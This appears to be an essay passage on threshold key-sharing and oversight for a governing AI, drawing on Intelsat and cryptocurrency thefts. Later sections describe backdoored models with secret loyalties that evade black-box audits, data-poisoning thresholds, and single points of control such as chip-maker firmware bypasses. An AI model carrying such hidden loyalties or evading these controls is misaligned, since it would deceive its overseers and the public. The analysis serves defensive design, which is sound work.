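Any group that needs several approvals can get stuck, and Intelsat dealt with this by lowering its threshold over time. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes but needed another 12.5% for fourteen kinds of important decision. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, so the European members could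 delay a launch but not block it indefinitely. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

A threshold that falls over time might suit repairs to a governing AI. If six of nine keyholders had to approve a correction to a pension rule, the number could drop to five after 60 days, provided independent testers had passed the new version. The same rule would be dangerous for copying the AI's weights or replacing keyholders, because a plotter with the support of five keyholders would only have to wait.

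Sharing control could also make a project slower than its rivals. MacAskill lists bureaucracy among the drawbacks of his plan, and thinks it might lead the project to fall behind or to mishandle a dangerous AI. He proposes making the project large enough to stay ahead despite delays. Members would pool their money for training runs perhaps three to ten times bigger than anyone would otherwise attempt, and a big enough lead would give them time to pause. This works only if members keep their promise not to train rival models and outsiders can't catch up.

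Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, a year after its founding, and covered the whole world by 1969. This speed is weaker evidence for shared control than it seems, because an American company, COMSAT, ran the project day to day and had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed. The allies voted on major decisions. An AI project could copy that arrangement, but the manager would need oversight because it would have daily access to the model.

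Adding members also increases the number of people who could leak the weights. Splitting the key adds little to this risk, since any five of the nine shares in MacAskill's proposal reveal nothing. Spreading the data centres across nine countries is riskier, because each site would run decrypted copies and would need guards, technicians and reliable hardware.

Inspections would catch large-scale tampering more easily than a single theft. *International Security Applications* suggests thoroughly testing one chip in a thousand. If somebody sabotaged 1,000 chips, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. But stealing a model may take only one sabotaged chip, which they would have a 0.1% chance of finding. Other checks would have to catch it, such as cameras, guards and random allocation of chips to buyers.

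### Why would the strongest country agree?

The United States would give up the most under these plans, so its consent is the hardest to get. MacAskill would offer it a majority of the votes, half the data centres, other countries' money and talent, and priority access to scarce chips. He also thinks the other founders could apply pressure. For example, the Netherlands could threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, or several countries could start a rival project, as Europeans did with Airbus.

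Intelsat shows that a leading country may share control even when nobody forces it to. The United States had the technology and money to build a satellite network alone, and other governments put no substantial pressure on it to share. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which a purely American network would not have provided. It accepted that its influence would shrink, and from 1973 its share of the votes was capped at 40%.

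Intelsat's members had votes but could not disable the satellites, and the American armed forces kept separate systems. Giving eight governments a switch that can turn off the United States' most powerful technology is a much bigger concession, and MacAskill's doubts about the kill switches suggest that an American government would give up the switches first in negotiations. Without them, the allies would have influence as long as the United States followed the rules, but only the split key would protect them if it stopped.

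Whether a country would stay in such an agreement depends on what it expects from racing instead. *International Security Applications* models two rival blocs that can either cooperate or race. It concludes that both might cooperate if winning the race is worth about 1.5 times as much as the current balance of power, the first to defect has at most a 75% chance of winning, and a race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe.

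If the current balance is worth 1, and losing and catastrophe are both worth 0, the first to defect can expect 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, slightly more than it would get by cooperating. Cooperating is better only if catastrophe is worse than losing, or if the risk is higher than 10%. A government that was confident of winning or thought the danger exaggerated would have good reason to race.

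A country is therefore most likely to accept limits while it is still unsure who will be ahead, which is also when it has the least reason to believe AI will be powerful enough to need them. MacAskill thinks an international project would be more likely if American leaders expected AI to improve explosively, but he thinks they will more probably see it as something like electricity or the internet. He has also become less sure that the project is desirable, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI do what its developers intend.

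## How many keys should there be, and who should hold them?

MacAskill would require six of nine founders to decrypt an AI's weights, and Buterin would require all three of his international bodies to keep the chips running. Basic probability shows how much protection these thresholds provide and what their drawbacks are.

Suppose each of nine keyholders has a 10% chance of being corrupt, meaning that a plotter could get their approval by bribing, threatening or hacking them. Suppose too that they are independent, so one being corrupt doesn't make another more likely to be. Under a 6-of-9 threshold, the plotter needs at least six corrupt keyholders. The chance that a particular six are corrupt and the other three are honest is 0.1⁶ × 0.9³. There are 84 ways to pick the six, so the chance that exactly six are corrupt is 0.0061%. Including the cases with seven, eight or nine raises the chance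 of capture to 0.0064%, or about one in 15,600.

Honest keyholders can also fall ill, miss a flight or lose their shares. If six of nine keyholders must take part and each independently has a 10% chance of being unavailable, four or more will be missing about 0.83% of the time, leaving too few to act.

| Threshold | Chance of capture | Chance that the group can't act |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-9 | 5.3% | 0.0003% |
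| 5-of-9 | 0.089% | 0.089% |
| 6-of-9 | 0.0064% | 0.83% |
| 7-of-9 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 9-of-9 | 0.0000001% | 61% |

Going from five approvals to six makes capture 14 times less likely and failure to act nine times more likely. That is a worthwhile trade-off for retraining, because a group that fails to act can usually try again the next week.

A bigger group is better still if the keyholders are independent. A 14-of-21 rule, which keeps the same two-thirds proportion, cuts the chance of capture to less than one in a billion and the chance of failing to act to 0.06%. But if there is also a 1% chance that a single cause corrupts everybody, such as a flaw in software they all use, the risk of capture is 1.006% under the 6-of-9 rule, about 157 times what it was, and 1.000% under the 14-of-21 rule. The twelve extra keyholders then barely reduce the risk, whereas halving the chance of a shared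 flaw would roughly halve it.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The 10% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true probabilities for a governing AI. But even at 20%, independent corruption would capture a 6-of-9 group only 0.31% of the time, less than a third of the risk from the shared flaw.

### The Ronin theft

In March 2022, thieves took more than $500 million in cryptocurrency from Ronin, a blockchain built for the game Axie Infinity. Any withdrawal needed signatures from five of the nine validators, the computers that held the keys (Fortune, 2022).

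Ronin's *Back to Building* explains how the thieves got five signatures. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the validators, and the Axie DAO, a separate organisation, ran another. In November 2021 the DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign on its behalf, to help with a rush of new users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. The attackers compromised one Sky Mavis employee, got into the company's systems, took control of its four validators and used the old permission to get the fifth signature. The company didn't notice for six days because it had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea's Lazarus Group.

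The earlier method shows how little protection the nine keys gave. If the nine keyholders are independent and each has a 10% chance of being corrupted, a 5-of-9 rule has a 0.089% chance of capture. If one company runs four of the keys and those four are always corrupted together, the chance rises to 4.1%, because the plotter needs only that company and one other keyholder. With the forgotten permission, the chance is 10%, the same as for a single key.

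Ronin responded by adding validators, aiming for 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. More validators help only if different people run them on different systems. Chainflip, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies, had 150 validators when it lost about $12.6 million on 21 November 2026. According to White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*, a transaction needed 100 of them, and the key changed every three days. If each validator had independently had a 10% chance of being corrupted, the chance of at least 100 being corrupted would have been about one in 10⁶².

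Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation. The attacker registered as a new validator, which was enough for the existing validators to accept its connections. A flaw in a networking library in the validator software then let the attacker run code on their machines and copy the key shares. The first theft came less than 20 hours after the validators began accepting these connections, too soon for the three-day change of keys to help.

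Whatever the threshold, no single cause should be able to corrupt enough keyholders to authorize an action, or disable enough to block one. Under a 6-of-9 rule, at most three keyholders should therefore share a software supplier, an employer, a cloud provider or a government that can give them orders. Three groups of three could each use different signing software. A bug in one program would then expose only three keys, and a crash would leave six working, which is still enough to act.

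*Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*, a 2025 study of networks built on top of blockchains, similarly recommends that at least two independent versions of the software that verifies transactions check each other. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns against leaving controls on AI hardware to one supplier or one country. If even three of the nine keyholders are always compromised together, however, the chance of capture is 0.16%, about 25 times higher than if all nine were independent.

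### One lost key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research, a leading society of cryptographers, was unable to decrypt the votes in its 2025 online election of officers. Three trustees each held a share of the key, and decrypting the result required all three shares so that no two trustees could collude. After voting closed on 16 November, two trustees supplied their shares, but the third had irretrievably lost his. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that the association voided the election and ran it again with a 2-of-3 threshold, clearer written procedures and a replacement for the third trustee, who had resigned.

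If each trustee independently has a 10% chance of losing a share, a 3-of-3 rule fails 27% of the time and a 2-of-3 rule only 2.8%. But a 2-of-3 rule lets two trustees collude without the third, as readers pointed out in comments on Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). One reader suggested 3-of-5 instead.

| Threshold | Can't act, at 10% loss each | Capture, at 10% corruption each |
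|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |

The 3-of-5 rule protects better than 2-of-3 against both misuse and lost keys. Three trustees would have to collude instead of two, and access would survive the loss of two keys instead of one. The rule requires two more trustees, which is a small burden for a learned society and a smaller one for a government.

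The cryptographers could vote again, but a country that lost the only key to its AI's weights might have to train a new AI. Requiring every keyholder to take part is therefore a poor choice for any key that protects stored data. It is more tolerable for signatures, if the enforcement point has a rule for accepting a replacement key.

### Who could be trusted with a key?

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose testing the independence of anyone who supervises an AI company by asking who can fire them and who pays their pension. They also cite NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software that could endanger astronauts. A keyholder should pass the same test of independence, but also needs to understand what they are signing, withstand threats and legal orders, and have some claim to decide on the public's behalf.

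| Candidate | Independence | Competence | Exposure to threats and orders | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | High between rivals, lower between allies | High in large states | Stronger states can pressure weaker ones | Strong at home, weak abroad |
| Courts | Good where judges have secure posts | Good on law, poor on software | Legislatures can change the laws that bind them | Strong on legality, weaker on policy |
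| Legislatures | Poor when the government has a majority | Mixed | Parties can punish members | Strong |
| Companies | Poor if they built the AI or sell to its owner | High | Must obey their home government | Weak |
| Civil society | Depends on who funds it | Varies widely | Governments can cut funds or ban groups | Moderate |
| Randomly chosen citizens | High | Low without advice | High once somebody knows their names | Strong, as with juries |

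States are the natural keyholders for an AI that governs the whole world. MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than any one of them, because each member fears domination by the others and few democratic leaders want to be dictators. He concedes that his nine founding countries would be unrepresentative and that the arrangement would be unjust to most of humanity. Foreign keyholders make less sense for one country's AI, since few voters would let another government block a repair to their pension system.

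Within a country, parliament has the best claim to a key, but a prime minister with a majority might effectively control that key. Giving the opposition its own key partly solves this problem. Courts are an awkward fit for routinely approving updates, because a judge who approved one might later have to hear a case about it. They are better suited to vetoing unlawful orders and reviewing emergencies afterwards.

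The company that built the AI understands it best, which is a reason to hear its evidence but not to give it a key, because it may already have other ways to access the AI. MacAskill's plan lets companies invest but not vote. Civil society groups that hold keys, such as universities or bar associations, need funding that no single government or company can withdraw. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest funding the evaluators of AI companies from a pool that every company pays into and an independent body manages. Keyholders could be funded the same way.

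Randomly chosen citizens are the hardest keyholders to corrupt in advance, because nobody knows who they will be. Adding more of them also improves security more than adding other keyholders does, because random draws are independent. A faction supported by 20% of adults would win six or more of nine randomly drawn seats about 0.31% of the time, but would have less than one chance in a billion billion of winning 66 or more of 99. A large panel that voted on how to use one key would therefore be much safer than a few citizens with a key each. The panel would need expert advice, though, and whoever chose the experts would have a good deal of influence.

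No candidate does well on every test, which is a good reason to mix them. A country might give three keys to parliament, including one to the opposition, three to independent public offices such as the auditor and the ombudsman, and three to civil society and a citizens' panel.

### Blocs, terms and empty seats

The bloc rule described earlier, which requires two approvals from each group of three, is most valuable when members of a bloc are likely to be corrupted together. If each bloc has a 10% chance of being corrupted as a unit, the chance of capture is 2.8% under a plain 6-of-9 rule and 0.1% under the bloc rule. If the nine keyholders are independent, the bloc rule lowers the chance of capture only from 0.0064% to 0.0022%, and it raises the chance that they will be unable to act from 0.83% to 8.2%.

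Terms of office should be long enough that keyholders don't need to please whoever might reappoint them, and staggered so that nobody can replace them all at once. Staggering isn't enough if one person fills every vacancy. With nine-year terms and one vacancy a year, a president would have chosen eight of the nine keyholders after eight years. If each bloc had its own appointing body, the president could choose at most three. The rules for dismissal need the same care, because a keyholder who can be dismissed at will, as IANA can dismiss the root key's outside officers, isn't fully independent.

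An appointing body can also do damage by leaving seats empty. Under a plain 6-of-9 rule, if each keyholder has a 10% chance of being unavailable, one vacancy raises the chance that the group can't act from 0.83% to 3.8%, two raise it to 15%, and three to 47%. The rules should name a successor for every seat in advance and give that person the seat automatically after, say, 30 days.

Keeping the keyholders' identities secret makes them harder to bribe or threaten, but it also prevents outsiders from noticing if one company controls four of the keys. A reasonable compromise is to publish which bodies hold keys and who appoints their members, while hiding the names of citizens on the panel until their service ends.

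Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish who made a decision but to let only the supervisor know who objected, so that a junior person can say no without being punished. With nine known keyholders, publishing the six who approved an update also exposes the three who didn't. A joint signature would protect them better if its signers could be identified only with a split tracing key.

### A threshold for each power

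ZKsync, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, has separate thresholds for freezing, unfreezing and updating the network. In 2024 it had a security council of twelve. Three members could freeze the network for 12 hours, according to ZK Nation's *Schedule 2*, an older version of the rules. According to OpenZeppelin (2024), a security firm that reviewed the system, nine members could freeze the network for up to seven days or end a freeze early, and six could approve an ordinary update. The threshold for updates could be lower because elected delegates had already voted for them.

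Later, a proposal posted on Goverland called for cutting the council from twelve members to eight by dropping the four individuals and keeping the eight organisations. It kept most thresholds at the same percentages, so nine of twelve became six of eight. Equal percentages don't give equal protection, though, because blocking a long freeze takes three refusals on the smaller council instead of four.

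Nine keyholders for a governing AI could use the same approach, with a low threshold for brief, reversible actions and a higher one for actions with lasting effects. The numbers below are one possible set.

| Power | Approvals | Takes effect | Lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stop | 3 | At once | After 24 hours |
| Long stop | 5 | At once | After 14 days |
| Resuming early | 6 | At once | Doesn't lapse |
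| Ordinary update | 6, with two from each bloc | After 30 days | Doesn't lapse |
| Emergency repair | 7, with two from each bloc | At once | After 30 days, unless confirmed as an ordinary update |
| Amendment | 7, with two from each bloc | After six months | Doesn't lapse |

Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a single "no-go" from any station can hold a rocket launch. That works because a delayed launch hurts nobody. Stopping an AI that pays pensions hurts people, so requiring three approvals seems wiser than requiring one. If any three of nine keyholders could order a stop, and each independently had a 10% chance of being corrupt, there would still be a 5.3% chance that enough of them were corrupt to order one. That risk is tolerable only because the stop ends after a day.

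A mild option also matters because people hesitate to use a drastic one. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never its strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

Letting a shutdown expire is risky, because a dangerous AI would restart by default. To reduce this risk, the servers could restart with the most recent version that nobody suspects. Any four keyholders who still had doubts could also refuse to renew the AI's run permit.

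Three keyholders could also abuse short stops by ordering a new one every day. ZK Nation's *Schedule 3* prevents this on ZKsync. After one short and one long freeze, the council can't order another until an emergency upgrade has passed. An emergency upgrade needs approval from the council, the Guardians and the ZKsync Foundation, so the council can't keep the network frozen on its own.

Requiring seven approvals for amendments may be safer than requiring eight or nine. If replacing a keyholder counted as an amendment, a threshold of eight would mean that two lost shares could make it impossible to replace anyone. The six-month delay adds protection without that risk.

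### Delays, and when to skip them

*Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* recommends a delay of at least 30 days before important non-emergency changes, so that users who dislike a change can take their money out first. Citizens can't leave a governing AI so easily, but a delay still gives testers time to examine the new version, journalists time to ask who benefits, and courts time to block it. If the update fixes a pension error, the delay means another month of wrong payments, which the government can correct afterwards.

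A system can also weaken a veto so that it delays a change instead of blocking it. Under ZK Nation's *Schedule 4*, if ZKsync's security council won't or can't approve an update that the delegates have passed, five Guardians can approve it instead. The update then takes effect 30 days after the review period began. This arrangement would suit a routine repair to a governing AI, but not the release of its weights.

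For some failures, a response within 30 days, or even two hours, is too late. Chainflip's first automated warning appeared eight minutes after the first theft, but it went to a channel that nobody had connected to the alarm system. Chainflip's governors replaced the keys and paused the service within an hour and 50 minutes of the theft, by which time almost all the money was gone.

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) provides the best evidence on emergency powers. It sorts these powers by scope, from one account to a whole network, and by who can use them: a fixed set of keyholders, a delegated council or a full vote. Across 705 attacks on blockchain systems, how long it took to contain the damage varied with who had the authority. Narrow measures, such as freezing one account or feature, succeeded at least as often as broad ones and were slightly faster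 at the median. This may be partly because narrow measures suit easier cases, but it's still a reason to let keyholders freeze payments to one suspicious contractor without stopping all pensions.

A small group can also act quickly before a larger one makes the slower decision. After thieves stole from the Cetus exchange in May 2025, a small group on the Sui blockchain, which hosted the exchange, froze $162 million, and a later vote approved its recovery with 90.9% support.

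An emergency repair to an AI is riskier than a freeze because it changes what the system does. Skipping the 30-day delay also removes the outsiders' chance to object, so the repair should need more approvals than an ordinary update. If each keyholder has a 10% chance of being unavailable, an attempt to collect seven approvals, with two from each bloc, would fail 9.6% of the time. Giving each keyholder an equally reliable deputy would cut this to 0.09%. But it would also give a plotter two people to try for each seat, raising the chance of capture from 0.0002% to 0.017%, which seems acceptable for emergencies.

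### When emergencies become routine

Emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency. Elem and Talmon give the example of Israel, which has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948. Some Israeli laws may be valid only while the declaration lasts, so each government has a reason to renew it. Ronin's forgotten permission also outlasted the need for it, on a smaller scale, and an expiry date would have cancelled it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends that rules for controlling AI hardware lapse unless reauthorised.

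Expiry works only if renewal is at least as hard as the first use. Otherwise keyholders will renew out of habit. In the table above, a repair lapses after 30 days unless it passes the ordinary process, including the tests it skipped. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a research programme for another blockchain, lists how to ratify, review or reverse emergency actions among its open questions, so even experienced communities have not settled this.

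Someone other than the keyholders should review their decisions, perhaps a court or a parliamentary committee. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that reviewers of AI companies judge a decision by whether the people involved disclosed the evidence, stated their doubts and answered warnings in writing, rather than by how it turned out. Keyholders should be judged the same way, because they would soon hesitate to order a stop if they lost their posts over every one that proved unnecessary.

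Publishing the number of emergencies would help, but ten in a year could mean that the keyholders are watchful, that the AI is badly built, or that someone is declaring emergencies to avoid the 30-day wait. Publishing the stated reasons would be more informative, especially if reviewers check how many of the repairs couldn't have waited.

The Israeli example also suggests that each emergency repair should be as small as possible, and that the team should keep the previous version working so that the keyholders can let the repair lapse without interrupting services. If a repair contains the only working code for paying pensions, the keyholders will approve it at the end of the month whatever else it contains, because otherwise no pensions would be paid.

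## Where can one person or body still take control?

A threshold counts only the people who use the system as its designers intended. A plotter will look for other ways in, and some of them may need the help of a single company or official who holds no key at all. To find them, take one power at a time:

1. List every route to it, including theft, bribery, legal orders, forged software and changes to the rules.
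2. For each route, write down the smallest group whose cooperation is enough. Count people who take orders from the same boss as one.
3. Find the smallest group on the whole list. Its size is the real number needed to act.

Security engineers do something similar with attack trees, which break an attack into its basic steps. *How hard can it be?* (2024) defines a minimal attack as a set of steps that succeeds but would fail if any one step were missing. Minimal attacks with few steps are the main threats.

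### Six keyholders and one chip maker

Suppose a country's servers load new weights for its governing AI only if six of nine keyholders have signed them. A small processor beside each AI chip counts the signatures, and it automatically installs any new firmware (built-in software) that the chip maker has signed.

| Route to loading altered weights | Smallest group | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the altered weights | Six keyholders | 6 |
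| Replace the other keyholders first, then sign | Seven keyholders | 7 |
| Issue firmware that skips the count | The chip maker | 1 |

One person or body is actually enough to act. Raising the threshold to nine would change the first row but not the last. The chip maker might require two engineers to approve each release, but if its chief executive can order both of them to approve, the chief executive can still act alone.

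The obvious fix is to have the processor require new firmware to be signed by six keyholders as well as the maker. The third route then requires seven parties, so the smallest group on the list is six again. This works for later firmware updates, but it doesn't help if the maker built a hidden bypass into the chip at the factory.

The method gives only an upper limit, because finding another route can lower the number but never raise it. It also ignores how hard each party is to corrupt. A large chip maker may well be harder to corrupt than one keyholder, but a plotter needs signatures from six keyholders. If each of nine independent keyholders has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least six are corrupt is about 1 in 15,600. The chip maker is then the weaker route unless its own chance of being corrupt is lower than that.

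The same list shows whom the public has to trust. *Trust a Few* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) works this out for cryptographic protocols, which rely on assumptions such as a key staying secret. It lists the minimal attacks and the assumptions that would stop each one, then proves that the least a protocol must assume is a smallest set of assumptions that stops them all. In one example, the protocol can do without the secrecy of one person's key, although two people's keys seem to matter.

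The proof doesn't cover people and companies, but its reasoning applies to them too. Four honest keyholders are enough to stop the first two routes in the table, but only an honest chip maker can stop the third. The public therefore has to trust at least four keyholders as well as the chip maker, and adding more keyholders would not remove the need to trust the maker.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the sum at more than $1.4 billion and calls the theft the largest in cryptocurrency ever recorded.

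Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, which stores its keys offline. At least three authorised people had to approve each transaction through a web page run by a supplier, Safe{Wallet}. The attackers compromised the computer of one of Safe's developers and changed how the page worked, but only when Bybit was about to use this wallet. The signers saw a routine transfer, but they signed a request to replace the program that controlled the wallet with one belonging to the attackers, who then needed no more signatures.

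Every signature in the Bybit attack was genuine. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* quotes early findings from the security firm Sygnia, which traced the attack to Safe's cloud storage and found no compromise of Bybit's own systems. Three signatures were required, but compromising one supplier was enough to obtain them. A higher threshold would hardly have helped, because any additional signers looking at the same falsified page would also have seen a routine transfer.

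The signers could still have caught the fraud on the separate devices that held their keys. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved the request without checking its full details there. But Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what such devices would have displayed and found that the false and real requests looked much alike, since neither was in a form that people can read. Bybit had also approved a similar-looking request in January. The researchers conclude that anyone planning security should expect people to sign things they can't read.

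Rivas and colleagues also criticise the choice of wallet. Bybit mostly needed simple transfers, but the wallet would carry out almost any instruction, including one to replace its own program. A simpler wallet would have had no such instruction to abuse, and a separate service could have compared each request with a fixed policy. For a governing AI, a signature given for a pension repair should likewise never be able to change the keyholders, whatever the screen showed.

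Extra checks don't help if they run on equipment the attacker controls. In October 2024, thieves took about $50 million from another cryptocurrency project, Radiant Capital. According to Four Pillars, a research firm that may invest in projects it covers, Radiant's developers checked the transaction on Safe's page and ran a simulation of it. Both looked normal because malware was altering the data on its way to the signing devices.

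### Making requests readable

In May 2026, a group of wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched a standard for readable requests. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) explains how it works. For each kind of request, somebody writes a description of what it does and adds it to a public registry. Independent reviewers check the description and sign a statement that it is accurate. If the signer's wallet accepts statements from those reviewers, it shows the description in place of the raw data.

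By 7 May the registry had 346 descriptions covering 44 projects, which Four Pillars calls a small fraction of those in use on Ethereum. Sourcify, which helps develop the standard, guesses in its *Introduction to ERC-7730* that the standard might handle 99% of cases. It also warns that a listing in the registry doesn't make a description safe. Signers have to rely on the reviewers, and if all nine keyholders of a governing AI relied on the same reviewer, that reviewer could mislead them all.

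Four Pillars doubts that readable requests alone would have saved Bybit, since attackers who control a web page can make it display any description. The signers would have had to read the description on the separate device. They would probably have stopped if its screen had shown that the request would replace the wallet's program.

Readable requests would suit some powers over a governing AI well. "Replace keyholder 4" or "stop all payments to this contractor" fits on a small screen. New weights are harder, because nobody can check a description against billions of numbers. The people who prepare the file could get the keyholders to approve a different file from the one that passed its tests. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap. They recommend signing each saved version of the model during development, then having an independent party verify that the deployed version matches an authorised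 one.

The testers could also give each keyholder the hash of the file they tested, through a channel that the training team doesn't run, and each keyholder could compare it with the hash on their own device. That would defeat a falsified screen by confirming that the keyholders were signing the file that the testers saw, but the testers may have missed a problem in it.

### Loyalties older than the keys

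A secret loyalty trained into the model before the keyholders take over is especially hard for them to notice, because nothing about the file looks wrong. The model will still serve somebody else's interests even if all nine keyholders examine, sign and guard the file.

More keys don't help here, since they would only protect the corrupted model better.

Banerjee and Aarne think executives deserve particular scrutiny because they can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. A plotter may not have to change much, since in research Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion weights.

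Tests of the finished model are a weak defence. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, researchers trained three small models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician. The models did so in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger the loyalty, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the trigger. Auditors using five fixed sets of questions and prompts found nothing in any of the models when they didn't know who the politician was, and their best result when they did know was 17%.

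Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor picked out planted examples even when they were a small part of the data, though it became less precise as their share fell to about 3%. A real attacker could use a far smaller share. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that even if a filter caught 99.9% of planted text, an attacker could get enough past it by poisoning about 0.0003% of a very large model's training data. The auditors also need to know they have received all the data, so the developer has to keep tamper-proof records from the first day of training.

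Banerjee and Aarne also suggest buying AI from several developers and having their models check one another's work. A plotter would then have to corrupt at least two companies. This protection disappears if one company built its model from the other's.

### Makers of chips and security modules

Keyholders who release weights only to protected processors depend on the chip maker in another way. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the maker burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates for the chip's public key. If those secrets leak, or the maker mishandles the keys it uses to certify chips, the protection fails. A dishonest maker could presumably certify a fake chip that reported the approved program while copying everything. Nine key brokers that all trusted this maker's certificates would send their shares to the fake chip.

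Trask and colleagues recommend reproducible builds for the software above the chip. The developers publish the source code and set up the build so that anyone who repeats it gets an identical file with the same hash. Outsiders can then tell which source code the hash in a processor's report corresponds to. One honest person can expose a substitute by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch.

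The lowest layers of firmware are closed, so only their maker can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues accept this as unavoidable, but note that the layer is the same for every customer, so a data centre's operator can't use it to single out one victim, and that users can refuse to deal with chips running old versions. This is reassuring for a company protecting its test questions, but a governing AI would be a much more valuable target, and a government might be willing to weaken everybody's chips to reach it.

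Using chips from two rival makers makes theft harder only if the design requires the chips to agree, as in the earlier proposal for paired processors that both count the signatures. If the brokers send their shares to any approved chip from either maker, then each maker is a way in, much as each certificate authority is on the web. The second maker then protects the country if a supplier stops delivering, but makes theft easier.

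Hardware security modules are simpler, because the nine keyholders can buy theirs from different makers, with no more than three relying on the same maker.

### The first key ceremony

Before the first ceremony, there are no keyholders who could object to the organiser's decisions. The organiser chooses the room, the software and the devices, and perhaps the nine keyholders as well. The organiser could also install a different list of public keys on some of the servers, in which case the nine keyholders' keys might not control those servers.

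Distributed key generation removes the dealer, who could keep a copy of the key. For this protection to work, each keyholder should bring a device that the organiser has never handled, running software that someone they trust has rebuilt from source. Afterwards, keyholders or their inspectors should compare the list stored on every server with the list from the ceremony, then check that the servers reject an update with too few signatures.

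None of this can prove that nobody copied the weights before the ceremony. If a company trained the model first and encrypted it later, its engineers had months to make a copy. Holding the ceremony before training starts is much safer, because the weights then never leave protected machines unencrypted. A government that adopted an existing commercial model couldn't do this. It could order the company to destroy its copies, but it would have to rely on inspections, whistleblowers, and heavy penalties to enforce the order.

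### Backups, checkpoints and lost cards

Developers routinely save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. The last few are nearly as capable as the finished model, so any of them would be worth stealing. If one administrator can read the backup store, that person can copy the AI alone, even if copying the official version requires several people's approval.

This weakness is awkward to fix because checkpoints also help auditors. Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to keep a snapshot from every training step so that investigators could trace when someone tampered with the model. They note that this would need enormous storage. It would also create thousands of files that someone could steal. A sensible compromise is to keep a signed hash of every checkpoint but the full weights of only a few, encrypted so that a threshold of keyholders must act together to decrypt them.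 The hashes would prove which stage of training each file came from, but investigators could examine only the checkpoints whose weights had been kept.

Recovery procedures can create a similar weakness. Keyholders will eventually lose cards or forget passwords, and somebody has to issue new ones. If a single office does this for all nine, an official there could issue six replacement cards in an afternoon and use them to act as six keyholders. Replacing a card should therefore take as many approvals as replacing the person who holds it, and the other keyholders should be told before the new card works. This slows recovery, so two or three lost cards at a bad time could leave the group unable to act.

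### The state that hosts the data centres

A government can send police into a data centre, threaten the staff and keep them there for weeks. If the other key shares are abroad, it can't decrypt stored copies of the model, but the running servers already hold decrypted weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that users of protected processors must also trust the cloud company to guard the hardware against physical attack, and after a seizure the government would control access to that hardware.

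A government could take control quietly through legal orders. Trask and colleagues argue that reading data inside a protected processor would take collusion between the cloud company and the hardware maker. In their pilot, the cloud company was Google and the AI chip came from NVIDIA. Both are American, so a US government that could compel them to cooperate would be a single point of control. American courts might forbid such an order, but keyholders in other countries couldn't count on that.

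Someone who seized the servers would gain less if the machines erased the AI's weights when tampered with, or if the AI needed permits to run that the other keyholders could refuse to renew. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes recent work that links a processor's report to evidence that the machine is a particular registered one in a secured data centre. Brokers could then refuse to send keys to a chip that somebody had moved. These measures would delay an attacker, but a state with good engineers might eventually defeat them.

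Spreading the data centres over several countries makes it harder for one host country to shut the AI down. But if every site runs a complete copy of the model, each host has a chance to steal it. Dividing the model between countries would prevent this, but any one of them could then shut the AI down.

A national AI is hosted by the same government that the keys are supposed to restrain. Key shares held abroad might prevent that government from decrypting a backup, but they can't protect the nine keyholders' homes or the judges who hear their complaints. The remaining protections are the law and soldiers and police who will refuse an illegal order. Treaties between countries have the same limit, as Ukraine found when Russia broke its security assurances.

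### Whoever can change the rules

On 1 April 2026, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange, after getting two people to sign away control of it. According to *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, any two members of a five-person council could change how the exchange worked. The attackers, whom Drift linked to North Korea, had spent months posing as a trading firm. They met Drift's staff at conferences, helped fix small problems and deposited more than $1 million of their own.

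The attackers then got two members of Drift's council to sign transactions whose real effect was to transfer administrative control. A signed transaction on Solana, the blockchain Drift used, normally expires after about 90 seconds. The attackers used a feature that keeps it valid indefinitely, so they could wait for a good moment. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026), Drift described a "rapid takeover" of its council's powers.

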